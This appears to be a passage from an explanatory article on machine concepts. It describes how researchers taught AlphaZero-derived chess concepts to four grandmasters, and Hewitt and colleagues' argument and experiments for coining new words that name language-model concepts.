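- **Can another system learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
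- **Is it new to people?** They checked whether they could rebuild the direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.

Four of the world's best players then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

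| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. This seems to waste time, but the pawn move weakens the opponent's king and makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster given this puzzle chose a more natural bishop move. This player solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines. The teaching did not always work. For another concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces over winning back a lost pawn, a grandmaster found the right move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

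The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". All four players improved, but they solved only 11 more puzzles between them, and there was no comparison group. They may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the concept, or the later puzzles may have been easier. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, it improved much more with positions that illustrated the concept than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar test with people would show whether they had learned the concept or just become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

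It is also unclear how many of these concepts are new. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual principles. Grandmasters already have the concepts of space, king safety and material, and may have gained a better conception of when each one matters.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no names for what they learned from the puzzles. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI systems need new words for each other's concepts. A familiar word can mislead a developer, who may label an internal direction "harm" and then stop checking whether it represents harm. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation followed whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues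 would give the network's concept its own name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have not yet found.

A useful new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair round a table would almost never be useful, while a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues add that people must be able to grasp a new concept from what they already understand, which is one reason for teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters rather than beginners.

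The researchers tested the proposal by adding words to a language model's vocabulary. They used data about which answers people prefer to adjust only the list of numbers that represents each new word, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One word stood for a human requirement about the length of an answer, and putting it in a prompt helped to control length. Another stood for variety, and using it in a prompt made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and the researchers used it to study what kinds of answers the model favours.

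The first two words show that developers can teach a model a new word for something people want. But English already has words for length and variety, so these tests provide little evidence about concepts that people lack. The third word comes closer to naming such a concept. Still, a name doesn't explain the concept, so a developer has to study the answers the word produces to find out what the model treats as good. A new word can also end up referring to a proxy. If people prefer longer answers, a word meant to stand for quality might stand for length instead.

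Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough, even though people may always be able to write a longer description, because long descriptions are hard to use and combine. Without the word "house", for example, it would be much harder to talk about houseboats and courthouses. To the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, they reply that systems that surpass people will probably widen the gap.

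The experiments by Spangher and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a longer description is always available. For 65 concepts, even the best wording they found did not let one model recover another's rule as well as it recovered simple rules. A model's description of its own concept may also be inaccurate, since a model's answers can be influenced by a state that it cannot describe. People have similar gaps. For example, few can say how they recognise a friend's face.

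A developer could test such a description much as Spangher and colleagues tested theirs. She would ask the model to explain what it counts as harmful and give the explanation to someone who has never seen the model's answers. That person would then predict which of 100 new requests the model will refuse. If the predictions are no better than those of someone who has only the ordinary word "harm", the explanation has conveyed nothing useful about what guides the model's refusals.
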